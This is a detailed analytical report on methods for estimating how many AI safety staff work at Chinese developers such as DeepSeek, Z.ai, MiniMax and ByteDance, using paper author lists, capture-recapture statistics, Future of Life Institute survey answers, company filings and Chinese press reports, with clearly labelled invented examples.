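Counting staff is easier than tracing their careers because it only requires establishing whether two author entries on the company's papers are the same person. The best evidence is the name in Chinese characters, from a homepage, a thesis or a conference programme. Failing that, two entries with the same company and several of the same co-authors are probably one person. If some pairs remain unresolved, the counter should give a range, so that 20 entries with three doubtful pairs become "17 to 20 people".

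### Contributor lists in model reports

Developers often release a model with a technical report that credits a large part of the company, so being listed as an author is almost no evidence of whether someone works on safety. DeepSeek's [V3](https://arxiv.org/abs/2412.19437) report of December 2024 has 197 authors, and the company had fewer than 200 employees two months later.

 A few of DeepSeek's lists do group people by function, however, and Zegart and Johnston recorded the headings in the company's first five reports:

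| Report | Authors | Headings and number of people |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM, January 2024 | 86 | Separate list of 53 non-authors: Data Annotation 36, Business 8, Compliance 7, Design 2 |
| V2, May 2024 | 156 | Research & Engineering 105, Data Annotation 31, Business & Compliance 18, two headings at once 2 |
| Coder-V2, June 2024 | 39 | Core Contributor 4, Contributor 35 |
| V3, December 2024 | 197 | Research & Engineering 148, Data Annotation 30, Business & Compliance 17, two headings at once 2 |
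| R1, January 2025 | 194 in the PDF | Core Contributor 18, Contributor 176 |

None of the headings in the V3 list mentions safety, so a strict count is zero. A loose count is 18, which is everyone under Business & Compliance, including one person whom DeepSeek also listed under Research & Engineering. The January 2024 list had seven compliance staff and eight business staff. If the proportion was the same in December, about eight of the 18 did compliance work. Even those eight may have worked partly on contracts or data protection, which have little to do with a model's output.

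The lists are even less informative about the technical tiers. Anyone who trained V3 to refuse harmful requests would probably be among the 148 people in Research & Engineering, and some annotators may have labelled safety data. The count of zero safety staff shows only that DeepSeek did not give safety its own heading.

The R1 headings rank people by how much they contributed, not by what they did. Matching names against the V3 list shows many of their roles, but newcomers aren't on that list. A purely alphabetical list gives even less information, because it doesn't distinguish the head of a safety team from an engineer who fixed one data file. On an ordinary paper, the first author usually did most of the work and the last one supervised it, so a counter can at least guess who led a safety project.

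The same method applies to reports on Moonshot's Kimi models, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM. Anyone counting should first look for headings that group names by function, then check whether any of the names also appear on the company's safety papers. A chapter on safety testing is evidence that somebody did the tests, but it doesn't show how many people did them unless the report names them.

Even the length of an author list can be uncertain. The names in the PDF of the R1 paper differ from those on its arXiv page. Zegart and Johnston give the combined total as 200 in one place and 201 in another, while the differences they list imply 199.

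Author lists pooled over several years also include people who have left. In an update, the Hoover Institution (2026) counted 356 authors across seven DeepSeek reports, up to V4 in April 2026, under a stricter inclusion rule. DeepSeek had about 300 employees in July 2026, so at least about 50 of these authors had left or had never been on staff. Yet 31 people appear on all seven reports, the same number as on all five in the earlier study. Either almost nobody in that group left, or DeepSeek kept crediting people after they left.

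### Estimating the people no list names

Capture-recapture estimates an unknown total from the overlap between two partial lists. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and count how many are marked. If only a few are, the lake probably holds many more fish than the two catches combined.

For safety staff, the two catches are the company's safety authors in two different years. Call their numbers n1 and n2, and call the number of people on both lists m. If the first list contains a certain share of the team, it should also contain about that share of the people on the second list, so m/n2 is roughly n1/N, where N is the size of the team. Solving for N gives n1 × n2/m. With short lists this tends to come out too high, and it fails completely when m is zero. The Chapman formula corrects most of the problem by adding one to each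 number:

**N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1**

Suppose a company has 14 safety authors one year and 18 the next, with 5 people on both lists. The formula gives 15 × 19/6 − 1, or about 47. The two lists name 27 different people, so about 20 would be missing from both. If 9 people were on both lists instead, the estimate would fall to about 28, five more than the 23 people named.

The uncertainty is large even if every assumption holds. The usual formula for the variance is:

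**(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m)/((m + 1)²(m + 2))**

With an overlap of 5, the standard error is about 11.5, which gives an approximate 95% range of 24 to 69. Since the lists already name 27 people, the range becomes 27 to 69. With an overlap of 9, the range is about 23 to 34.

### Turnover and other errors in the overlap

The formula assumes that the same people work on the team in both years. If some leave and others replace them, fewer names can appear twice, and the formula mistakes the departures for a large hidden team. Take a team that has exactly 30 members each year, of whom 14 publish in the first year and 18 in the second:

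| Share of the team replaced between the years | Expected overlap | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 29 |
| One third | 5.6 | 42 |
| One half | 4.2 | 54 |

The estimate is about right for the second year if people only join, and about right for the first if people only leave. When both happen, as they usually do at a fast-growing startup, it is too high for either year.

Anyone who knows roughly how many people left can correct for the departures by multiplying n1 by the share who stayed. With the 15% yearly departure rate from the job-postings example, 14 becomes 11.9, and the estimate falls from 47 to about 40. Using two lists from the same year, such as paper authors and speakers at technical events, would avoid most of the problem. But the same well-known researchers may dominate both lists, which creates a different error.

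That error arises whenever some people are much more likely to appear than others. If a team of 30 had 10 researchers who each had an 80% chance of publishing in a given year and 20 engineers who each had a 20% chance, the lists for two years would each have about 12 names, with about 7 appearing on both. The formula would then give about 20 people instead of 30. The estimate also leaves out staff who never publish.

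Interns raise the estimate instead, because most of them appear once and then go back to their universities. If 4 of the 14 authors and 5 of the 18 were interns, none of them on both lists, removing them would cut the estimate from 47 to about 25. Mistaken name matches can also distort the estimate. In the version with an overlap of 9, if two of the matches are actually different people whose names are spelled the same, the overlap falls to 7 and the estimate rises from 28 to 35.

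### Why authors and staff differ

Growth in Chinese safety research is weak evidence of staffing at the six developers. *The State of AI Safety in China* counted nearly 15 frontier safety papers a month in the six months to spring 2024, up from 6 a month in the previous seven months. Over the same period, the number of key groups fell from 13 to 11 because Concordia AI had made its inclusion criteria stricter. In July 2026, Concordia's *AI Safety in China* newsletter announced a new edition, which counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

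Universities account for much of this work. EconoTimes reports that the 2026 edition identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, so companies and state-backed laboratories have at most eight between them. One of the eight is presumably Shanghai AI Lab, which is not among the six developers and co-authored roughly a tenth of the papers. Dividing the national paper count by a typical number of papers per researcher would therefore mostly estimate the number of academics.

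Unpublished work biases a company's count downwards. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine Chinese developers, including all six in this report. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the models, and only nine had them at or before launch. The companies may have tested many of the others privately, in which case there are no author lists from which to count the people who ran those tests.

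Some kinds of safety work are also easier to publish than others. Delaney and colleagues considered interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish, while some research on defending models against attack could help attackers. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep safety methods private when these can improve a product, and some researchers may not want to write a paper. Author lists therefore probably miss a larger share of the people who build safeguards than of those who study interpretability.

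Companies have different rules about whom to credit, and those rules can change. DeepSeek left all 53 of its annotation, business, compliance and design staff off the author list of its first report, but listed 40 of them as authors on at least one later report. Its author count rose from 86 in January 2024 to 156 in May 2024, and a reader could mistake part of that increase for hiring. A company that credits everyone will look better staffed than one that names only the main researchers, even if their teams are the same size.

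Including honorary and student authors makes the count too high. In the invented jailbreak paper, the laboratory head and the two interns are three of the nine people in the loose count. A company that sponsors many student projects could add dozens of such names to the count in a year while employing only a few safety researchers.

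## What companies say in surveys and filings

The quickest way to find out how many safety staff a company has would be to ask it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, does this in a survey for its AI Safety Index, which grades AI developers on their safety practices. Of the six Chinese developers, only Z.ai has replied with a number. Companies also publish staff figures in stock-market filings, but these are useful mainly for finding the size of the whole workforce.

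### What the institute asks

In one survey question, the Future of Life Institute asks companies about teams "focused primarily on technical AI safety research", such as scalable oversight, dangerous-capability evaluations, interpretability and risk modelling. It asks for each team's name, mission and approximate number of technical FTEs, meaning researchers and research engineers. It also asks companies to distinguish between immediate product safety and "forward-looking/fundamental research". The full wording appears in the answers that the institute published in July 2025.

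These two kinds of work correspond roughly to product safeguards and frontier safety research. One difference matters for Z.ai, because the institute gives training on human feedback as an example of product safety, and much of that training is ordinary post-training. The question mostly excludes content compliance. Moderators and people who prepare regulatory filings are not researchers or research engineers, so a company with 100 content reviewers and no technical safety team could truthfully answer zero.

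The institute also uses "FTE" loosely. It asks companies to count each person once, under their main team, so the result is closer to a headcount. The total leaves out an engineer on a product team who spends one day a week on refusal training, and it counts a member of the safety team as one even if they spend one day a week on other work.

Companies may skip any question in the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and the institute publishes their answers in full after the grading. It acknowledges in its methodology that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Companies have some reason to overstate their numbers, since the experts who award the grades read the survey answers.

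### Who answered

The table below shows what each company told the Future of Life Institute about its safety teams in three editions of the institute's *AI Safety Index*. The July 2025 entries come from the institute's response list (Future of Life Institute, 2025), the December entries from the *AI Safety Index* (2025), and the rest from the 2026 edition.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
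|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Declined to answer this question | Three teams, 20 to 30 people | One team, 10 or more people |
| DeepSeek | No survey returned | No survey returned | No survey returned |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not in the index | No survey returned | No survey returned |
| OpenAI | Areas of work, no number | Team names, no number | Team names, no number |
| Anthropic | No survey returned | Team names, no number | Team names, no number |
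| Google DeepMind | No survey returned | No answer printed for this question | No answer printed for this question |
| Meta | No survey returned | No survey returned | Team names, no number |
| xAI | Two teams, of three people and one | No answer printed for this question | No survey returned |
| Mistral | Not in the index | Not in the index | No survey returned |

The index did not cover Moonshot, MiniMax or ByteDance in any of these editions. The institute chooses companies partly from a public ranking of their models, so the absence of these three is not evidence that they refused to answer.

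Companies returned 13 surveys over the three editions, and only three included a safety headcount. Two came from Z.ai and the third from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI reported a team of three working on both long-term research and jailbreak prevention, and one other person on product safety. Because the team of three does both kinds of work, xAI's answer can't be divided neatly between the two technical tiers.

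A list of team names is a poor substitute for a headcount. OpenAI named seven subteams and projects in December 2025 and eight in July 2026. The addition was Preparedness, the team concerned with severe risks. OpenAI had already published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, so the longer list probably reflects a fuller answer rather than a new team.

The 2026 edition also seems to contain a misprint. An answer about changes to "3.1 Pro", a Google DeepMind model, appears under both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Z.ai's answer about its teams shows no sign of the same problem. Still, any number from the printed table is worth checking against the company's own response file where the institute has published one, as it did in July 2025.

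### Z.ai's three answers

In July 2025 Z.ai, which then answered as Zhipu AI, told the institute that the size of its safety teams was confidential. By December it had named three teams, for evaluation, safety and post-training, and put their technical staff at "20~30", but it preferred not to describe what they did (December index, p. 108).

In its July 2026 answer, on page 120 of that edition, Z.ai named a single team, the "Safety Center", with "10+" technical staff. It described the team's mission as immediate product safety, including jailbreak prevention, safety classifiers and an "online safety controller".

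It would be easy to conclude that Z.ai had cut its safety staff by half or more. But the two figures cover different teams, and "10+" has no upper limit, so a centre with 25 people would fit it. Suppose that the December total was 25 and that the Safety Center has 12 people. Both answers are then consistent with growth, no change or a cut:

| Invented case | Evaluation, late 2025 | Post-training, late 2025 | Safety team, late 2025 | Safety Center, mid-2026 |
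|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team grew | 6 | 11 | 8 | 12 |
| No change | 5 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Safety team shrank | 3 | 4 | 18 | 12 |

The Safety Center may also have taken in people from the other two teams, which only evidence about a reorganisation could show.

The December figure is hard to interpret even without the later one. Z.ai had more than 1,000 employees at the end of 2025, and 30 people seems too few for all of its evaluation and post-training work plus a safety team. The company may have counted only the members of those teams who worked on safety, in which case the figure is close to a count of the two technical tiers. If it counted everybody, a large part of the 30 are ordinary post-training staff.

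Z.ai's 2026 answer provides no evidence that it employs anyone in frontier safety research. The institute asked about forward-looking work in the same question, and Z.ai described only product safety. However, in July 2025 the company told the institute that, before releasing its latest model, it had tested what the model could do after extra training on dangerous tasks. The tests covered biology, chemistry, persuasion, cyber-offence and politics. At least some of this is dangerous-capability testing, so somebody at Z.ai was probably doing frontier safety work for part of their time. If those people belonged to a general evaluation team, a count of dedicated safety teams would miss them. The best entry for Z.ai from the 2026 survey is therefore "10 or more" for product safeguards and "unknown" for frontier safety research.

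Some of Z.ai's other answers also changed, which should lower a reader's confidence in all of them. In July 2025 it said it had published a safety framework and was still implementing it, but a year later it said it had not published one yet. When asked whether it had a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence controllable, it answered yes in July 2025, "No, but we're working on it" in December, and yes again in July 2026. Different employees may have filled in the forms, or they may have understood the questions differently, and the same could have happened with the question about teams. Z.ai seems less likely to have exaggerated deliberately when it answered "10+", since that number makes it look worse than its earlier answer did.

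### What silence can show

DeepSeek didn't return a survey in any of the three editions, and Alibaba Cloud didn't return one in either of the two that covered it. This is poor evidence that they have no safety staff, because Anthropic didn't return one in July 2025 either, and it was one of the three highest-graded companies in that edition.

A rough calculation shows how little one should change one's mind. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has at least ten technical safety staff. Suppose also that 60% of companies with such a team would ignore the survey, compared with 80% of companies without one. After the company fails to answer, the chance that it has the team is:

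**(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 43%**

The percentages are guesses, but the result stays close to 50% unless companies with safety teams are much more likely to answer than companies without them. A company with a policy of ignoring such surveys will ignore every edition whatever its staffing, so counting DeepSeek's three non-responses as separate pieces of evidence would wrongly lower the figure to 30%.

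Companies can have reasons for not answering a survey that are unrelated to their staff numbers. Mistral, a French developer that also returned no survey in 2026, told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). DeepSeek and Alibaba also release such models and may have the same objection. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, which may put off some companies.

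A company that doesn't return a survey may also still have the staff it reported earlier. xAI reported four people in July 2025 and returned no survey a year later. The institute's 2026 edition found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but the missing survey doesn't show whether those four people had left.

A company that stays silent has passed up a chance to publish a number in a setting where competitors published at least the names of their teams. The institute grades that silence as information about the company's transparency. A headcount estimate should record the company's figure as "not disclosed" rather than zero.

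Public documents can partly fill the gap when a company does not answer. Alibaba Cloud did not, but the Future of Life Institute credits it with two layers of safety work, in the Qwen model team and in Alibaba's security team. This doesn't provide a headcount, but it suggests that counting only people on Qwen would give too low a number.

### Total staff in company filings

Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January 2026 and must now publish regular accounts. Z.ai's early filings are easy to miss because they appear under its registered English name at the time, Knowledge Atlas Technology.

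Knowledge Atlas' *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* gives 1,094 permanent employees at the end of the year. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives 415 full-time employees on the same date. Neither company breaks down its total by function where the figure appears.

A prospectus, which a company issues before it first sells shares to the public, is usually a better source for such a split, but its categories are usually broad, such as research and development, sales, and administration. Engineers who build safety classifiers would normally be under research and development, along with everyone who trains the models. Content-compliance staff could be in any category, depending on whether the company treats their work as engineering, operations or law. This breakdown can set an upper limit on the number of technical safety staff, but the limit is too high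 to be much use at a company where most employees are researchers and engineers.

The totals are more useful for calculating the share of staff who work on safety. The institute stopped collecting evidence for its December index on 8 November 2025, less than two months before the date of the 1,094 figure, so Z.ai's 20 to 30 people were about 2% to 3% of its permanent staff. Dividing by the smaller workforce of mid-2025 would give a somewhat higher share. For a total to match the "10+" of 2026, readers can check the company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, published under its new name, Z.AI Co., Ltd.

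Z.ai also counts only "permanent" employees in its total, and MiniMax only "full-time" ones, which probably excludes most interns and contractors. If a hypothetical count found 25 people working on safety at Z.ai and 5 of them were interns, safety staff would make up 20 of its 1,094 permanent employees, or 1.8%, instead of 2.3%.

### Why spending doesn't reveal the team

Both companies report their spending by function, but not in enough detail to show what they spend on safety. The main categories are research and development, selling, and administration.

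Z.ai's accounts show that spending on a safety team can be too small to notice in such categories. The company, listed as Knowledge Atlas, paid its employees RMB 1,363 million in 2025, including shares, or roughly RMB 1.25 million for each person on the year-end payroll. At that average, 25 safety staff would cost about RMB 31 million, or about 1% of the RMB 3,180 million the company spent on research and development. That spending rose 45% in one year, so a reader of the accounts could not tell if the team had doubled.

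Research spending is also a poor guide to overall hiring, because so much of it goes to computing. MiniMax spent US$253 million on research and development in 2025 but US$84 million on pay for all its employees, including those in sales and administration. The company attributes the growth in its research spending mainly to cloud services for training models.

Rising administrative costs don't necessarily mean that a company has hired compliance staff. Z.ai's nearly quadrupled in 2025, which the company attributes partly to hiring more administrative staff. Some of the new employees may have worked on regulatory filings for models. But Z.ai was preparing to list its shares, so it would have needed more people in finance and law even if the rules on AI had stayed the same.

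### Moderation without a headcount

MiniMax says its content-compliance work includes a monitoring system that runs 24 hours a day, automatic screening combined with manual review, and a complaints procedure. These descriptions don't include staff numbers.

If people did round-the-clock monitoring, keeping one seat occupied for all 168 hours of the week would take 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, or about five after allowing for holidays and illness. Three seats would take about 15 people, nearly 4% of MiniMax's full-time employees.

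These figures are not lower bounds for MiniMax, however, because it might use software for monitoring at night, with one person on call, or pay an outside firm for the manual review. MiniMax had 765 suppliers at the end of 2025 and names cloud computing, advertising and professional services as their main fields. Moderation isn't listed, but a list of main fields could easily omit a single contract with a moderation firm.

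MiniMax also spreads the work across departments. Its business teams are responsible for spotting and preventing risks day to day, the legal team designs and coordinates the system, and internal auditors check it. A product manager who spends a few hours a week on content rules would be part of this system without being safety staff. Counting everyone with some responsibility for risk would therefore include much of the company, but a count limited to people with "compliance" in their titles would probably miss many of the reviewers.

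### Sustainability reports

Companies listed in Hong Kong also have to report on environmental, social and governance matters. The exchange's rules call for a breakdown of the workforce by gender, age group, employment type and region, but not by function, so a company can comply without disclosing how many people work on safety.

MiniMax's first sustainability report, part of its annual report, identifies 24 issues as important to the company's business. The only one with "safety" in its name is occupational health and safety. The report covers AI safety under "product responsibility", where it lists content security, the security of algorithms and models, data security and ethics review. These items belong to different categories in a staff count. Content security is mostly content compliance, model security may be product safeguards, and data security is ordinary information security,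 which falls outside all three tiers. A single figure for "AI security staff" based on such a list would need to be split by category to be usable.

Z.ai's first *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) covers the company and its subsidiaries for 2025, the same boundary as the financial accounts. The Chinese edition has separate sections for technology ethics (科技倫理) and information security (信息安全), which at least separates two meanings of *anquan*. Any staff figures should be in the appendix on key performance. A reader should compare the Chinese and English wording before assigning those figures to a tier.

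Sustainability reports from larger groups cover far more than AI models. A group-wide count of content reviewers at Alibaba, Tencent or Baidu would mostly cover people who check product listings, posts or search results.

### Who checks the figures

Some parts of an annual report are checked more than others. An outside auditor, Ernst & Young in MiniMax's case, examines the financial statements, but the total number of employees appears outside them, in management's discussion of the business. MiniMax's own departments reviewed the data in its sustainability report, and its board approved the text. The Hong Kong exchange disclaims responsibility for the accuracy of Z.ai's results announcement.

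The headcounts of 1,094 and 415 are nevertheless probably reliable. Directors of a listed company can face legal penalties for publishing false information, and payroll records make the total easy to establish. A company risks much less by exaggerating its safety headcount in a voluntary survey. The exaggeration is also harder to disprove, because the company can say it defined "safety" more broadly than its critics do.

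### Testing a disclosed number

If a newspaper reports that a Chinese developer "has a 60-person AI safety team", the reader first needs to know what question the company was answering. If a journalist asked in Chinese how many people work on *anquan*, the company may have included everyone from content reviewers to network engineers. If the number came from the institute's survey, it should include only researchers and research engineers.

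The next step is to list the teams behind the total. In this invented case, 35 of the 60 people review content, 10 work on information security, and 15 build classifiers and test for jailbreaks. Information security staff don't count, which leaves 50 safety staff across all three tiers, including 15 in the two technical tiers. If the company won't name the teams, an outsider can use 60 as an upper limit for the technical tiers, provided the company has no safety staff outside that total.

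The next thing to check is the date of the count, which may be months earlier than the article's. As with team lists, dividing an old count by a newer workforce total can create a false trend.

Finally, whether an outsider can check a company's number depends on its form. An outsider could confirm Z.ai's "10+" by finding ten people whose papers or professional profiles place them in the Safety Center. The same method could not confirm "20~30", because even a list of 25 names would not rule out another 10 people who publish nothing.

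## Reorganisations and Chinese-language reporting

Few Chinese developers publish staff figures, but Chinese journalists often report on their reorganisations. These reports can include details that job adverts and papers lack, such as who runs a team and which employees moved into it. Most English readers see only a shortened translation, whose writer had to choose whether to render *anquan* as "safety" or "security".

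### How the news gets out

Many of these stories start when employees tell a journalist about a new department or pass on an internal email. Technology outlets such as 36Kr then publish the news, often without confirmation from the company. Remarks at staff meetings leak in the same way. *字节AI数据部门“升咖”，但还是没有交给科学家* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese business-commentary account 字母榜, quotes leaked minutes in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that half of the core researchers took part in labelling data. ByteDance has large separate teams for this work, so comparing the two companies' departments by name would be misleading.

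Companies also publish their own news on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. A WeChat post is good evidence of a team's existence and name, but many are recruitment adverts. In October 2026, for example, ByteDance's Seed promised its new safety team computing resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams, AsiaOne reported. That promise was meant for applicants and doesn't show how many people are on the team.

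Conference talks can link a named person to a team, but speakers at safety events often work for organisations other than the developers. Concordia AI highlighted five speakers from its 2026 safety forum in Shanghai, including the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, and none of them works for any of the six developers.

### ByteDance's department for data and *anquan*

In August 2026, ByteDance had a new top-level department called AI数据与安全, "AI data and *anquan*", according to 36Kr's *继Seed、Flow后，字节又成立一个AI一级部门，直指「数据」*. It ranks alongside Seed, the AI product division Flow, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The report cites several independent sources, and ByteDance did not reply to a request for confirmation.

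The department grew partly out of Global Data, a team of about 100 people that Fu Yue, an early TikTok employee, set up in 2023. Global Data first served TikTok and Dola, the overseas version of Doubao, and later bought training data for Seed and checked its quality. It had product managers, data engineers, buyers, quality inspectors and people in 安全合规 (safety or security compliance). From June 2026 ByteDance merged it with other data teams, including the group's central data platform and a data platform in Flow.

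The new department's reported duties are to set data standards, find and buy data, synthesise and clean it, and evaluate its quality. None of these is in itself a safety duty, and 36Kr's headline presents the department as a move into data. 字母榜 compares it to a manufacturer's supply chain, in which engineers say what they need and the data staff find the material, organise production and inspect the result. Copyright, privacy and *anquan* come up only as problems to solve in the course of this work.

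The department's head is Wang Yinglei, also known as Adam Wang. He used to run TikTok's live streaming, and in August 2025 he took over a "platform responsibility" team that combined TikTok's core product staff with its trust-and-safety product staff, according to *消息称字节AI数据与安全负责人傅越将离职* (杨, 2026). Fu had also worked in TikTok's trust-and-safety department. These careers are some reason to take the second half of the department's name seriously, because both have experience of policing content, though nothing in their earlier jobs suggests research on severe risks. Wang also ran one of TikTok's largest sources of revenue, and Fu worked in e-commerce. 字母榜 thinks ByteDance wanted people who could manage a large organisation, and notes that neither is a model researcher.

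### How the report changed

Several other versions of the story soon appeared. Cheng adapted it as *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* for KrASIA, which publishes 36Kr's articles in English. TechNode, an English-language site about Chinese technology, published a two-paragraph brief based on a Chinese report by IT Home. 凤凰网科技's *曝字节AI数据安全负责人傅越将离职* (2026), from the technology desk of the news portal Phoenix, covered Fu's coming departure. DoNews' *字节跳动成立AI数据与安全部门* (2026) is a short item written by an AI model, according to its disclaimer.

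| Version | Name of the department | Change from 36Kr's report |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng | "AI data and security" | 上千人, roughly "a thousand or more people", becomes "more than 1,000 people" |
| TechNode | "AI data and safety" | The compliance staff and the figure of 1,000 disappear |
| 凤凰网科技 | AI数据安全, "AI data security", in the headline | The headline drops 与 ("and"), which turns two fields into one |
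| DoNews | AI数据与安全 | 安全合规, one function of the old team, becomes a duty of the whole department |

The change in the DoNews item matters most for a staff count, because a reader who saw only this version would reasonably think safety compliance was one of the department's main jobs.

Both English names are valid translations. ByteDance's vacancy for a Model Safety Analyst is on a team called "AI Data and Safety", which is almost certainly this department, so the company seems to prefer "safety". The near-identical advert uses the name "Seed Global Data Team", which is apparently the old name for part of the department, so the two adverts more likely describe one job than two.

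Chinese and English readers may understand a text differently even when the translation is official. The safety pledge that Chinese companies signed in December 2024 came out in both languages, but *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) cites it as a case where foreign readers partly imagined an agreement with Western ideas.

Some wording becomes milder in English. 36Kr wrote that ByteDance was still sorting out the merged department's structure and 优化人员 (literally "optimising staff"), which is often a euphemism for job cuts. Cheng's version mentions only clarifying the "organizational structure and staffing". Because ByteDance may have cut jobs, adding up the sizes of the merged teams could overstate the size of the new department.

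Department ranks can also be confusing. The Chinese term for ByteDance's top-level departments, 一级部门, literally means "first-level department". But TechNode reported in another brief that Seed's foundation-model team had created four "first-level departments" of its own, including one for post-training chat models. These four are several levels lower in the company than the data department.

### The figure of 1,000 people

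An earlier 36Kr exclusive, which the August report repeats, says that a thousand or more people (上千人) evaluated data for Seedance, ByteDance's video-generation model, and that each Seedance algorithm engineer often had more than ten data staff in support. Leading video startups consider a few dozen evaluators a large investment, according to 36Kr. The Seedance data staff helped to make the videos better, and the report doesn't mention any safety testing, although their number makes the department look like a huge safety team.

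It's also unclear how many of the Seedance evaluators belong to the new department. 36Kr describes the whole department as a data organisation of about a thousand people. If all the evaluators worked there, almost nobody would be left for language, coding and other models. Some of the evaluators may be contractors or work elsewhere in ByteDance.

A reader who knew only the unit's name and headcount could easily write that ByteDance has 1,000 people working on "AI data and safety". Someone else could shorten that to 1,000 safety staff, which is nearly as many people as Z.ai permanently employs.

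The real number of safety staff in the department is probably far smaller. Some compliance staff may check data against China's content rules, which would count as content compliance. Others may deal with licences or data protection, which fall outside all three tiers. People who label or review safety training data would also belong in content compliance, but no report says the department does this work.

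There is better evidence of work on product safeguards. Besides the analyst vacancy, ByteDance had earlier advertised for someone on the Seed Global Data Team to lead safety evaluations of Seed's models and allocate a team's resources, so the company planned for more than one person to do this work. There is no clear evidence that the department does frontier safety research.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of Global Data's original 100 people worked in compliance, that half of those 20 checked content, and that five others tested models for unsafe behaviour. The team would then have had 15 safety staff, with 10 in content compliance and 5 in product safeguards. The merger may have added some more, but 1,000 would be over 60 times as many. Leaving the department out because its main work is data would also be a mistake, since the count would then miss the people who test Seed's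 models.

### What visitors and Concordia AI report

Visitors to the companies sometimes hear things that employees would not say in public. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes nine days of meetings in spring 2026 with DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud and others. The writer warns that the hosts were trying to make a good impression and that the group met only a few people at each company. The writer doesn't name a safety lead or give the size of a safety team at any of the companies.

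In the most relevant first-hand observation, Moonshot technicians told the visitors that AI safety research was "overrated" and that the startup had too little computing power to need much research on the dangers of superintelligence. This should slightly lower an estimate of frontier safety research at Moonshot, but only slightly, because a few technicians may not know about or agree with everything their company does. It is hardly evidence about product safeguards. By late October, one of Concordia AI's briefings listed "Kimi curbs cyber offense" among its topics, so somebody at Moonshot was presumably working on misuse.

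A developer who trained AI agents at a company the writer doesn't name said the main difficulty was stopping the agents from hacking websites. The developer's team had written its own safety framework, drawing on work by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. This account is also first-hand, and it describes safety work by people whose main job is building agents, so only a count in full-time equivalents would include them. Because the company is unnamed, the example can't be added to the figures for any of the six companies.

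Other parts of the account are hearsay or the writer's own theory. In a late-night conversation, somebody told the writer China's internet regulator was taking a fairly relaxed approach to AI companies. If so, the companies might need fewer compliance staff than the written rules suggest. The writer also found that Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models followed the Party's line more closely than those of Z.ai and Moonshot, and suspected that company culture explained the difference. That could mean Alibaba and DeepSeek have more content-compliance staff, but a small team with good filters could produce the same result.

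Concordia AI's other briefings in autumn 2026 covered Z.ai's staged release of its GLM-5.3 model and DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking in agents. Both show that employees worked on safety-related problems, though the reward-hacking work could easily have been part of ordinary post-training. As with the Kimi item, neither indicates how many people were involved. No safety lead at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or Alibaba appears in the headlines and summaries of the 2026 briefings, whereas ByteDance's new safety team has a publicly named head, Yan Lin.

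DeepSeek also paid an outside organisation, Concordia AI, for safety testing. The resulting report, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, came out on 26 November 2026. Concordia AI's staff designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, so a count of DeepSeek's employees would miss this work. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the fee did not depend on the results, but readers of Concordia AI's other reports on DeepSeek should know about the payment.

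### Checking a press claim

Five steps are usually enough to tell whether a newly reported team belongs in a safety count. ByteDance's other reorganisation of 2026 is a useful test. In October it created Seed's Alignment & Preparedness team, which headlines called China's first such department.

1. Find the first Chinese report. IT之家's *国内首家，字节Seed设立单独的大模型安全与对齐部门* (2026) credits Sina Tech, while Yang (杨, 2026), in *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险*, credits the newspaper The Paper. Parts of the two texts are nearly identical and both describe the same internal email, so they count as one source. Caixin gives stronger support because it attributes the reasons for the change to ByteDance itself, and Seed's own WeChat post followed a day later. The claim to be "first" is weaker. Yang introduces it with 据了解 ("it is understood"), but IT之家 puts it in the headline as a fact. Z.ai had already reported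 a "Safety Center" in its survey answers, so the claim depends on what counts as a separate safety and alignment department.

2. List the verbs that describe the duties. Yang's report says the team will write model specifications, build safety evaluations, do alignment training, build safeguards and monitor risks. Apart from some of the alignment training, this is clearly work in the two technical tiers. The same exercise for the August department gives "set standards", "buy", "clean" and "evaluate quality", which describe data work.

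3. Look up the leader's earlier post. Yan Lin (严林) reports to Wu Yonghui, the AI researcher who runs Seed, so the team is part of model research. Neither Yang's report nor Zheng (郑), in *字节Seed单设安全部门*, gives Yan's previous job. A search of papers and professional profiles should use the Chinese characters, since many people share the spelling "Yan Lin".

4. Search for matching adverts. ByteDance's Alignment & Preparedness adverts describe the same kind of work, which supports the press reports. They also show the scale behind The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* (2026), whose "major" push consisted of ten vacancies. The existing staff came from Seed's Responsible AI team and part of its Chat team, and Zheng notes that the split between the two groups is not public. A counter who already has the Responsible AI team on a list must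 not add its members again under the new name.

5. Date the claim. The DoNews item says that ByteDance founded its data department on 11 August, but 36Kr says the merger began in early June, and the figure of 1,000 evaluators is older than the August report. For Seed's safety team, a careful entry dated 13 October 2026 would be "existing staff transferred from two teams, number unknown", with the ten vacancies listed separately.

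## Combining the evidence into a range

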